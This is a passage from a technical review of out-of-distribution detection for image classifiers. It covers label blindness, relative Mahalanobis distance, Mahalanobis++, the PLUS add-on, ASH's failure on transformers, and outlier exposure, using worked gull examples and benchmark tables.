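1. **The features omit expression.** Features that store only identity have a loss of $2 - 2\beta$. Features that also store expression have a loss of $4 - 2\beta$, because the two extra bits don't help with the task. The best features therefore contain no information about expression.
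2. **Choosing the known classes doesn't change this.** Suppose the training set includes three of the expressions and leaves out the fourth. The four people are still equally common in it, so the task and its best features stay the same.
3. **The unknown class is invisible.** Photographs with the fourth expression have the same distribution of features as the rest. Any score computed from those features has an AUROC of 50%.

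Yang and colleagues call this strict label blindness. When the features contain a little information about the labels, they use Fano's inequality to calculate a minimum error rate for predicting a label. With four equally common expressions, guessing is wrong 75% of the time. If the features contain 0.1 bits about expression, the error rate is still at least 58%. This limit applies to naming the expression, and the error rate for detecting a new one could be different.

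The theorem describes an ideal network that discards all information its task doesn't need. A real network may keep some of that information, and few labels are completely independent of a surrogate task, so we can't use the theorem to predict how badly a particular detector will do. The theorem is also consistent with detectors without labels succeeding on far inputs, because a photograph of a truck differs from one of a face in many ways besides expression.

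The first step holds however the training task was chosen, so it also applies to a classifier trained with labels. If the task is to name the known gulls, the ideal features omit anything independent of those names, including leg colour in the earlier example. Labels help detection only to the extent that unknown classes differ from the known ones in the same ways that the known ones differ from each other.

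### The adjacent OOD task

Standard benchmarks can hide label blindness because their unknown images come from other datasets and differ from the training images in many ways. Yang and colleagues therefore propose adjacent OOD detection, in which all the images come from one dataset. They randomly choose a quarter of its classes as unknown, train on the rest, and repeat the experiment with three different splits. Open-set recognition already splits datasets this way, so the main novelty is using the split to test detectors trained without labels.

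One argument that inputs from unknown classes are unavoidable in practice relies on a proof that a finite random sample might miss a class. The proof shows only that this is possible, and with enough data the risk can be tiny. A better argument is that a dataset can't include examples of classes that don't exist yet. A collection of medical images made today, however large, contains no examples of diseases that appear later.

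The experiments used three datasets of closely related classes: seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 dishes. The self-supervised detectors used either rotation prediction or SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. A diffusion-based detector covered part of each image and measured how well a generative model filled in the covered part. CLIPN, a vision-language model trained to recognise when a class name doesn't fit an image, had no further training on any of the three datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent for one version of each detector.

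| Detector | Expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, softmax score | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbour | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion model, perceptual distance | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, best-performing score on cars and food | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

The detectors trained without labels were close to chance, except for SimCLR on food. But on far inputs, with CIFAR-10 images as the unknowns, SimCLR's nearest-neighbour score had AUROCs of 99.7% for expressions, 98.1% for cars and 99.8% for food. A developer who tested only on far inputs would have concluded that the detector worked almost perfectly.

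CLIPN's results depended on its pretraining data. Many captions in those data name the car model or dish in the photograph, but captions with the word "angry" often accompany pictures without a human face, such as an angry fist. CLIPN's best result on expressions was 58.7%, using a different scoring method from the one in the table. Yang and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover models like CLIPN, because captions act as labels.

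The theorem also doesn't account for differences between datasets. On the same kind of split of CIFAR-10, SimCLR had an AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the classifier trained with labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR classes look less alike and that SimCLR learns more of the relevant features from this dataset.

Some of the difference between training with and without labels could come from the scores, because the labelled classifier used the softmax score and the self-supervised networks used distances. All of these networks except CLIPN also received images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which may be too small to show what distinguishes two similar cars. That would be real overlap, and it could help explain why even the labelled classifier reached only 69.2% on cars.

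### Does "no easy fix" follow?

Both arguments imply that some near inputs will look known to a detector, but they don't establish how many. The benchmark results give a rough upper limit. An unknown image that scores like a typical known one is ranked correctly in about half of its comparisons with known images. If a share $q$ of the near images scored this way and the detector ranked all the others perfectly, its AUROC would be $1 - q/2$. ASH's AUROC of 78.2% on ResNet-50 therefore means that at most 44% of near images can score like known ones. For the best NINCO result on ViT-B/16, 87.2%, the limit is 26%, so the features must contain some information that distinguishes most near images from known ones.

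Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found traces of unknown classes in models that classify documents and text. He deleted one class at a time from the training data, retrained the model, and compared detectors fitted only to the known classes with a linear oracle that had labels for the deleted class. Across 19 settings, the oracle's AUROC ranged from 87% to 100%, and no detector matched it. For the Mac hardware newsgroup topic, the detectors were near chance at 51% to 60%, while the oracle reached 88.2%.

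Calling the other classes "not detectable" is an exaggeration. When Balachandran deleted memos from a set of office documents, the Mahalanobis score detected them with an AUROC of 93.7%, against 98.5% for the oracle. The oracle had reached 100% when memos were in the training data, so removing the class lowered its AUROC by only 1.5 points. The model could represent what makes memos different almost as well without training on them, perhaps because it had already been pretrained on other documents. However, the oracle used a summary of how the model responds when parts of it are switched off, whereas the Mahalanobis score used the ordinary features, so their AUROCs aren't strictly comparable.

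Researchers who design detectors reply that known images alone can reveal more of this information than standard scores use. *CORE* (2026) reports that logit-based scores ignore part of the feature vector that still indicates whether an image belongs to a known class. Combining that part with the classifier's confidence gave the best average AUROC in its comparison, 84.9%, and ranked first in three of five combinations of network and dataset. Shin and Kim's add-on, which measures deviations in directions specific to the predicted class, improved near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of detector and network they tested. Neither method trains on unknown images.

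These results show that adjusting a score can help with near inputs, but there may still be "no easy fix" in the weaker sense that adjustments leave most of the problem unsolved. Adding Shin and Kim's signal to ASH on ResNet-50 raised the near AUROC from 78.2% to 81.3%, which removes about a seventh of the shortfall from 100%. A benchmark average also can't guarantee how well a method will detect the next unknown class, which might differ from the known ones only in a way the network ignores.

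A detector may still be useful even if it measures the wrong quantity. Doctors measure temperature to look for infection because fever and infection often occur together. The detector's usefulness depends on how often the substitute fails and whether anyone can predict when. Li and colleagues recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But this probability depends on what the unknown inputs look like, so their proposal faces the same difficulty as the methods they criticise. For detectors without labels, Yang and colleagues suggest a more limited remedy, adding a few labelled examples of the known classes.

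The main disagreement is over whether similar directions are useful for different near datasets. Li and colleagues showed that directions selected for ImageNet-OOD don't suit Textures or iNaturalist. But ImageNet-OOD excludes living things, iNaturalist contains only plants, and Textures shows patterns, so this is unsurprising. A more informative test would select directions on SSB-hard and apply them to NINCO. Shin and Kim's results are indirect evidence that some directions transfer between datasets, because their method chooses directions from known images and uses the same settings for every network and OOD dataset.

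## Detection scores designed for near inputs

Even without using any unknown images, a score can favour the feature directions that help detect them, if the known images reveal which directions those are. The plain Mahalanobis distance does not favour these directions, so variation that all gulls share can hide the few differences that distinguish an unseen species.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

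Splitting the distance to a class mean along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are uncorrelated directions in feature space, shows what each direction contributes:

$$\big(h-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h-\mu_c\big) = \sum_{d} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is the image's deviation from the class mean along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the normal variance in that direction. For a typical known image, each direction adds about 1 to the total, whether or not it helps tell classes apart.

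In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined the terms that add up to the Mahalanobis distance, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the terms were clearly larger for the unknown CIFAR-10 images than for the known CIFAR-100 images. In the remaining directions, the terms were similar for both groups and made up much of the total, which made the difference harder to detect. The AUROC was only 75.0%.

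Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training features regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_c \big(h-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h-\mu_c\big) - \big(h-\mu_0\big)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} \big(h-\mu_0\big)$$

In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians have the same mean and variance, so their terms cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, $\Sigma_0$ is much larger than $\Sigma$ because it includes the differences between classes as well as the variation within them. The subtracted term is then small, so most of the class distance remains.

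The score is also a likelihood ratio. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant, so

$$\log p_0(h) - \max_c \log p_c(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, S_{\text{RMD}}(x) + \text{constant}$$

This score has the same form as the earlier correction for bacterial DNA, but it uses Gaussians fitted to features instead of generative models of the raw sequences. The single Gaussian $p_0$ is used in place of $p_{\text{out}}$, so the score assumes that unknown inputs are spread over the same region as the training data without belonging to any one class. That assumption is reasonable for an unseen gull but poor for a truck.

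### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier knows two equally common gull species and has only two features. The first describes the wing pattern and averages −3 for one species and 3 for the other. The second describes brightness and averages 0 for both. Within each species, the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Over all gulls together, the first feature has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, because each species mean lies 3 away from the overall mean, and the second still has a variance of 1. The two scores are then

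$$S_{\text{Maha}} = (|h_1| - 3)^2 + h_2^2$$

$$S_{\text{RMD}} = (|h_1| - 3)^2 + h_2^2 - \left(\frac{h_1^2}{10} + h_2^2\right) = (|h_1| - 3)^2 - \frac{h_1^2}{10}$$

| Photograph | Features | Distance to nearest species | Distance to all gulls | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known gull, overexposed | (3, 2.5) | 6.25 | 7.15 | −0.9 |
| Unseen gull | (1, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| Truck | (3, 10) | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |

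The plain distance ranks the overexposed known gull as more suspicious than the unseen gull, and the relative distance corrects this. However, the truck in this example differs from the known gulls only in brightness, so it has the same relative distance as an ordinary gull.

### Results on CIFAR and bacterial DNA

Ren and colleagues first tested the score on networks trained from scratch. The table gives AUROC in percent.

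| Known and unknown data | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| Bacterial DNA | 66.5 | 53.1 | 69.0 |

The relative distance scored up to 15.9 points higher than the plain distance but at most 2.5 points higher than the softmax baseline, so it mainly fixed a score that had been worse than that baseline.

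The DNA experiment also showed that the plain distance can get worse at detection as the classifier improves. Its AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% by the end, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

The plain distance already worked well in a vision transformer that had been pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, its AUROC was 94.4%, compared with 93.1% for the relative distance. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning leaves few features that all classes share, so subtracting the second distance removes little noise. Before fine-tuning, the subtraction raised the same transformer's AUROC by 12.7 points.

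Adjusting the covariance matrix can also improve the plain distance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised the plain distance's average AUROC on OpenOOD's near inputs from 68.8% to 79.8% with a ResNet-18, and that it helped the relative distance too.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

Both distances assume that every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced many failures of the Mahalanobis score to feature vectors whose lengths don't fit this assumption. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, almost all vectors have about the same length. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, average length differed widely between classes, and extreme lengths were much more common within individual classes than they would be in a Gaussian cloud.

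The length of the feature vector distorts the Mahalanobis score. In this network, images with short vectors had small distances whether or not their class was known, and many images from unknown classes had short vectors. This also helps explain why the score accepts plain black or grey images, which vary so little that they produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40), for example, both become (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction matters. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of individual classes deviated from the shared covariance. Normalisation reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B. In a ViT-B/16 trained with carefully chosen augmentation, the deviation was only 0.05, and normalisation didn't change it.

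Normalisation consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models, averaged over the five OpenOOD datasets. The best result on NINCO came from ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, which missed 18.4% of the unknown images at the usual threshold. Much of that result may be due to the network, since detection varied widely between networks even without normalisation. ViT-B/16 missed 31.3% of the unknown NINCO images without it, while SwinV2-B missed 58.2% despite being the more accurate classifier.

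On the OpenOOD networks, normalisation also helps more when the plain distance performs worse. It raised the AUROC for near inputs from 55.4% to 74.7% on ResNet-50, but only from 79.0% to 79.9% on ViT-B/16.

*MahaVar* (2026) uses normalised features and considers both the distance to the nearest class and how much the distances vary across classes. Suppose a known gull has distances of 20, 90 and 95 to three species, and an unseen gull has distances of 20, 40 and 45. Their smallest distances are equal, but the known gull's distances vary more because it is much closer to one species than to the others.

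### How PLUS works

Normalised distances still use one covariance matrix for all classes. PLUS, the add-on that Shin and Kim propose, instead measures whether an image is unusual for its predicted class, in a small set of directions chosen for that class. It works in six steps:

1. Scale the training features to unit length and train a sparse autoencoder on them. This small network learns to rebuild each feature vector as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has 6,144 directions, one for each neuron, and at most 32 neurons are active for any one image.
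2. For each class, pick the 16 neurons with the highest average activation over its training images.
3. Convert the directions of these 16 neurons into perpendicular directions of unit length that span the same subspace. They form the columns of a matrix $Q_c$.
4. Project up to 300 training images of the class into this subspace, and compute their mean $m_c$ and covariance $V_c$.
5. For a new image, let the classifier predict a class $\hat{c}$, and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance within that class's subspace.
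6. Add this distance, with a weight of 0.5, to the score of an existing detector.

If $z(x)$ is the normalised feature vector and $b$ a constant vector that the autoencoder learns, the fifth step computes

$$D(x) = \big(u - m_{\hat{c}}\big)^\top V_{\hat{c}}^{-1} \big(u - m_{\hat{c}}\big), \qquad u = Q_{\hat{c}}^\top \big(z(x) - b\big)$$

The existing score $S_A$ and the new distance have different scales, so PLUS first standardises each using its mean $\nu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ on known validation images that the classifier labels correctly:

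$$S(x) = \frac{S_A(x) - \nu_A}{\tau_A} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{D(x) - \nu_D}{\tau_D}$$

For example, suppose an unseen gull is 1 standard deviation above the mean on the existing score and 3 above it on the new distance. Its total is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A known gull that is 1.5 above the mean on the existing score and at the mean on the new distance has a total of 1.5. The existing score alone would have ranked the known gull higher.

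The 16 neurons must be the same for every image of a class because the active neurons vary so much between images. On ViT-B/16, two images of the same class share on average only about 5 of their 32 active neurons. Without a fixed set, the images would have no common coordinates for measuring what is normal for the class.

The small subspace also makes it practical to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class. With 16 directions, the matrix has 136 distinct entries, few enough to estimate from 300 images, whereas using all 2,048 features of ResNet-50 would give it more than two million.

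A separate matrix for each class matters because classes vary in different ways. Suppose an unseen gull deviates from its predicted species by 0.1 in one direction and 0.06 in another, and that species has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.02 in those directions. The squared distance is $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$. If a shared matrix used an average standard deviation of 0.06 for the second direction, the squared distance would be only 2, and the gull would look typical.

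### What PLUS adds

PLUS raised the near AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven ImageNet networks. These results are weaker evidence than 126 independent successes would be, because all the combinations use the same two near datasets and the added signal for a given network is the same across all 18 detectors. They still show that the benefit isn't specific to one network or detector.

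PLUS improved the weakest detectors most. On Swin-T, another vision transformer, it raised ASH by 24.3 points, but only to 70.8%, still below the softmax score on its own. Comparing the best detectors with and without PLUS is more relevant. The table includes GEN, which measures the entropy of the classifier's probabilities.

| Network | Best near AUROC without PLUS | Best near AUROC with PLUS |
|---|---|---|
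| ResNet-50 | 78.2% (ASH) | 81.3% (ASH) |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.1% (RMDS++) | 81.5% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| Swin-T | 79.7% (RMDS++) | 81.6% (GEN) |

The best combinations score just over 81% on all three networks. When set to catch 95% of the near unknowns, they still wrongly flag 61% to 63% of the known images.

Part of the gain may not reflect better detection of new classes. With ASH on ResNet-50, PLUS improved the AUROC on NINCO by 1.5 points, to 84.9%, and on SSB-hard by 4.9 points, to 77.8%. But about 42% of SSB-hard images contain a known class. If the detector scored those images like other known ones, its AUROC on the remaining images would have to be almost 98% to give 77.8% overall, which is implausible given its 84.9% on NINCO. ASH with PLUS must therefore be flagging many SSB-hard images that contain a known class, and the benchmark counts these as successes.

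Shin and Kim also tested which parts of the method matter by changing them one at a time. The table gives the near AUROC of Mahalanobis++ with different versions of the added signal.

| Added signal | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| 16 random directions, covariance per class | 74.5 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| 16 most active neurons, shared covariance | 74.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 |
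| 16 most active neurons, covariance per class | 78.2 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| 16 main directions of each class (PCA), covariance per class | 76.7 | 81.6 | 81.4 |

On ResNet-50, nearly all of the gain requires both the right directions and a separate covariance for each class. A random subspace gives no gain, so measuring distance in fewer dimensions or treating each class separately is not enough. Sixteen random neurons from the autoencoder don't help either.

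The autoencoder itself is less important. Ordinary principal component analysis on each class's images did slightly better than the autoencoder on the two transformers and worse on ResNet-50. Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because it stayed within 0.9 points of the best choice of subspace on all seven networks, while principal component analysis fell as much as 1.9 points behind.

Combining two detectors often helps by itself, so PLUS was also compared with adding a second existing detector. On ResNet-50, adding PLUS improved near AUROC by 4.8 points on average, while adding a second existing detector improved it by 1.9. Adding PLUS to an already combined pair of detectors helped in all 714 cases.

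### The trade-off between near and far inputs

The same additions can make far detection slightly worse. When Shin and Kim added PLUS to Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16, far AUROC fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. On the three main networks, most combinations improved the average AUROC over the three far datasets, and none lowered it by more than about a point.

The losses were concentrated on Textures, where half of the 18 detectors got worse on ViT-B/16 and on Swin-T. On transformers, the PLUS distance alone has an AUROC of 74% to 78% on Textures, compared with about 89% on iNaturalist. According to Shin and Kim, this is because a close-up of a pattern contains no object, so it deviates little in the directions that describe the predicted class.

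The earlier model of two bell curves shows how a signal can help with near inputs and hurt with far ones. Suppose the existing score separates known from unknown inputs by $d_A$ standard deviations and the added signal by $d_D$. If the two are independent, the sum with a weight of 0.5 has a separation of

$$d = \frac{d_A + 0.5\, d_D}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}}$$

For near inputs with $d_A = d_D = 1$, adding the second signal raises the separation from 1 to 1.34 and the AUROC from 76% to 83%. For far inputs with $d_A = 2.4$ and $d_D = 0$, the separation falls from 2.4 to 2.15 and the AUROC from 95.5% to 93.6%, because the added signal contributes only noise. A smaller weight on the added signal reduces this loss, and Shin and Kim found that a weight of 0.25 kept most of the gain on near inputs.

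Replacing a score can reduce detection performance much more than adding to it. RMDS++ is the relative version of Mahalanobis++, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the subtraction. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Network and score | Near | Far | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ | 74.7 | 95.1 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-50, RMDS++ | 75.8 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 | 93.3 | 90.9 |
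| ViT-B/16, RMDS++ | 80.1 | 92.6 | 89.9 |

On ResNet-50, the subtraction improves detection by one point on near inputs but worsens it by ten on far ones. This is consistent with the worked example, where the subtraction cancels the truck's only unusual feature. Texture images may likewise differ from ImageNet in directions that don't separate the known classes from each other. On ViT-B/16, the subtraction has little effect on near or far inputs, so how severe the trade-off is depends on the network.

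Shin and Kim found a similar conflict in choosing the autoencoder's size. On six of the seven networks, the best number of neurons differed between near and far inputs. For ResNet-18, the PLUS distance worked best on near inputs with 24,576 neurons and on far inputs with 2,048. Still, near detection can improve with little loss on far inputs. With ASH on ResNet-50, adding PLUS gained 3.2 points on near inputs and lost 0.1 on far ones.

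### Why ASH fails on transformers

ASH leads on ResNet-50 but does no better than chance on ViT-B/16 and slightly worse than chance on Swin-T. ASH keeps only the largest activations, and detectors usually compute the energy score from what remains, so part of the failure could come from the energy score. Comparing near AUROC with and without the pruning separates its effect from that of the energy score. ReAct is a useful contrast because it caps large activations instead of discarding small ones.

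| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 75.9 | 62.4 | 73.2 |
| Energy after ReAct | 77.4 | 69.3 | 75.6 |
| Energy after ASH | 78.2 | 53.2 | 46.5 |

The energy score performs poorly on ViT-B/16 even without ASH, but on Swin-T, ASH causes almost all of the sharp drop in detection performance. ReAct also changes activations, yet it improves the energy score on all three networks, so changing activations does not necessarily make detection worse.

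A likely reason is the sign of the features. ResNet-50's features are zero or positive, and the small ones mostly carry weak evidence. Transformer features can also be strongly negative. Suppose a class has weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and a transformer produces features (5, 0.2, −0.1, −4). The logit is 5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 4 = 9.3. Keeping only the two largest values reduces it to 5.2, because the strongly negative feature contributed almost as much as the largest positive one. With ResNet-like features (5, 4, 0.2, 0.1), the same step changes the logit only from 8.7 to 9.

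*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* criticizes ASH and ReAct more generally for applying the same fixed rule to every network. A developer who chose ASH for its results on ResNet-50 and then switched to a transformer would have a detector that does no better than guessing.

### Perturbations, earlier layers and combinations of objects

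Other recent methods look for near unknowns in parts of the representation that standard scores ignore. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the directions in which known images vary least. It randomly perturbs only the part of a feature vector that lies in those directions and uses the distance the vector moves as the OOD score. A vector with a larger component in those directions generally moves further, so the score resembles ViM, which measures the size of a similar component directly.

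The method had an AUROC of 100% on a set of skin images, but the comparable score without the perturbation already reached 99.8%, so the task was too easy to show much benefit. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues tested the method on scenes, species and textures, but report no results for SSB-hard or NINCO. Their claim that it detects near inputs especially well still needs to be tested on those datasets.

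Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, use the earlier layers of CLIP. At each layer, they compare the image with the names of the known classes and compute a confidence. They then average the confidences from up to five layers, always including the last. They choose the layers without using unknown images, by looking for the combination whose confidences on known images are most concentrated.

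This raised the average near AUROC on ImageNet from 68.1% to 75.7%. The same kind of averaging made little difference on far datasets for vision transformers trained with labels. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute this contrast to CLIP's layers, which contain more varied information but still tend to produce the same predicted class.

OCO, a method by Dai and colleagues, looks for unusual combinations of objects. It divides an image's features into six parts, predicts a class for each, and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training images. A dog with grass would be a familiar combination, while a penguin that the classifier labels partly "camel" would produce an unfamiliar one. OCO uses a different confidence score depending on whether the predicted classes all agree, form a familiar combination, or form an unfamiliar one.

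OCO should help most when parts of an unknown object resemble different known classes. If all six parts of an unseen gull resemble the same known species, the combination doesn't show that the gull is unfamiliar, and the method has to rely on confidence alone. OCO also requires training a new classification layer and the component that divides the image, so it isn't purely post-hoc.

The next table compares the near AUROC of these methods with the best PLUS combinations on two networks.

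| Method | Network | SSB-hard | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH with PLUS | ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 84.9 | 81.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis with PLUS | ViT-B/16 | 74.9 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| OCO | ViT-B/16 | 73.2 | 81.8 | 77.5 |
| OCO | DINOv2 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 76.7 |
| Several layers | CLIP | 70.4 | 81.0 | 75.7 |

The comparison is only approximate because the networks and their training differ. DINOv2, for example, is a transformer pretrained without labels. On that network, another method, OODD, scored 76.2% on SSB-hard, higher than OCO, and the two methods tied on NINCO. OODD collects suspicious images while the system is in use and compares new images with them, so its results also depend on which images arrive.

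### Matching the score to the network

*A Systematic Analysis* compares 22 scores to find which kind of network each one suits. It tests them on VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The known data are CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each setting, the paper reports the group of leading scores with no statistically significant difference between them, which is more cautious than naming a single winner.

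| Unknown images | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and maximum logit | No single family |
| Far | Distances to class means and decision boundaries, nearest-neighbour scores | Scores based on what the main feature directions leave out, among others |

The study's near results call for caution. Its unknown images come from scenes, house numbers and textures, and a dataset counts as near if it is relatively close to the known data in CLIP's features, so the near group doesn't contain hard cases like those in SSB-hard. On OpenOOD's near group, energy and maximum logit have no clear advantage over softmax, even on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The study also compares unknown images only with known images that the classifier labels correctly, whereas OpenOOD uses all the known test images.

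The ranking of scores also changes with dataset size. On the smaller datasets, Mahalanobis++ usually beat the plain Mahalanobis distance but was rarely in the top group. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the plain distance was best in 6%.

The study links these differences to neural collapse. VGG-13's features had collapsed much more tightly around their class means than the transformer's, and tighter collapse favours scores based on those means and on the boundaries between classes. When minor feature directions were removed before scoring, VGG-13 mostly benefited from one set of directions for all classes, while the largest gains on the transformer came from directions specific to the predicted class. Shin and Kim found a similar pattern with principal component analysis, where class-specific directions helped more than the autoencoder's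 on both transformers but less on ResNet-50.

If collapse determines which scores work, a developer could measure it on the training data and choose a detector without any unknown images. *A Systematic Analysis* used VGG-13 to train a simple model to make this choice, then applied it to ResNet-18. The model selected about eight of the 22 scores. Compared with the strongest single fixed choice, the best of these reduced the shortfall from the best available score by 55% on near data and 80% on far data.

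Part of that advantage comes from trying eight detectors, and a developer without unknown images wouldn't know which of the eight to use. Random lists of the same length were worse on ResNet-18, but they did about as well as the model's recommendations on 47 ImageNet models and on the fine-tuned transformers. So far, then, measuring collapse helps to choose a detector only when the networks being compared are closely related convolutional networks.

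## Training on examples of unknown inputs

A developer who has some unknown images can train the classifier on them. Training can add new features, such as the leg colour that the gull classifier ignored, whereas post-hoc scores can only use features that the network already computes. But the training images have to represent classes that nobody has collected yet, so the benefit depends heavily on which images the developer picks.

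### The outlier exposure loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tune a classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers while it continues to learn the known classes. Training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x')\right]$$

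The term for known images is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the correct class $y$ has a high probability. The outlier term is lowest when all $C$ classes have the same probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images.

Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish three gull species, and one of the outliers is a pigeon. The table shows invented logits for the pigeon as training proceeds.

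| Stage | Logits | Probabilities | Outlier term | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (4, 2, 0) | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 2.14 | −0.87 |
| Partway | (3, 2, 1) | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 1.41 | −0.67 |
| Minimum | (2, 2, 2) | 33.3% each | 1.10 | −0.33 |

The derivative of the outlier term with respect to logit $c$ is $p_c - 1/C$. Before training, the derivatives for the three species are 0.53, −0.22 and −0.32, so gradient descent lowers the largest logit and raises the other two. This raises the pigeon's softmax score, and a higher score means a more suspicious input.

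Hendrycks and colleagues tested each classifier on several unknown datasets that were separate from the training outliers. The table gives the average AUROC of the softmax score.

| Known data | Training outliers | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
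| TinyImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |

On Places365, a detector that caught 95% of the unknown images also flagged 63.5% of the known ones before outlier exposure and 28.2% after it. These 2018 averages don't separate near from far unknowns. Encouragingly, the SVHN classifier could also detect letters from street signs, although the outliers used to train it were natural photographs.

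The method also works with generative models. These have no class probabilities, so Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the outlier term with a penalty that applies unless known images are more likely than outliers by a set margin. This reduced the tendency of such models to assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images they were trained on.

### Outliers that are too far or too near

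Suppose a detector gives each photograph a single score, and the scores follow $N(0,1)$ for known gulls and $N(2,1)$ for an unseen species. The detector is trained on equal numbers of known gulls and outliers, and the outliers' scores also have a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary between these two training groups is then halfway between their means.

| Training outliers | Mean | Boundary | Unseen gulls flagged | Known gulls flagged |
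|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 10 | 5 | 0.1% | Almost none |
| Other seabirds | 4 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Almost identical gulls | 1 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |

With trucks as outliers, the boundary is so far from the known birds that the detector accepts almost every unseen gull. If the detector used only a single scale, the developer could fix this by lowering the threshold, because the choice of outliers wouldn't change how the images rank. But a network has many features, and the outliers also affect which ones it uses. It can learn to be uncertain about trucks by responding to wheels and metal, without changing its output for any bird.

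Outliers that are too near cause a different problem. Suppose outliers are $r$ times as common as known images among inputs like $x$, and a share $\pi_c$ of those known images belongs to class $c$. Minimising the loss at $x$ gives

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\pi_c + \lambda r / C}{1 + \lambda r}$$

With three classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, a known image whose class is certain should get a probability of 100% if no outliers resemble it. The probability drops to 78% at $r = 1$ and 44% at $r = 10$, so the detector will flag more known images.

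The class with the largest $\pi_c$ still has the largest probability, so an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy. But the differences between class probabilities shrink, so a real classifier might lose some. If the known images are 60% one species and 40% another, the gap between their probabilities falls from 20 percentage points to about 3 at $r = 10$, and a small error in the network can reverse their order.

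Photographs of known classes have the same effect if they are among the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but the remaining millions probably still included other images of cats and trucks. They chose $\lambda$ to keep the loss of accuracy negligible. Mixture Outlier Exposure, a method for fine-grained images, blends known images with outliers to create examples meant to lie at an intermediate distance.

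### Synthetic outliers

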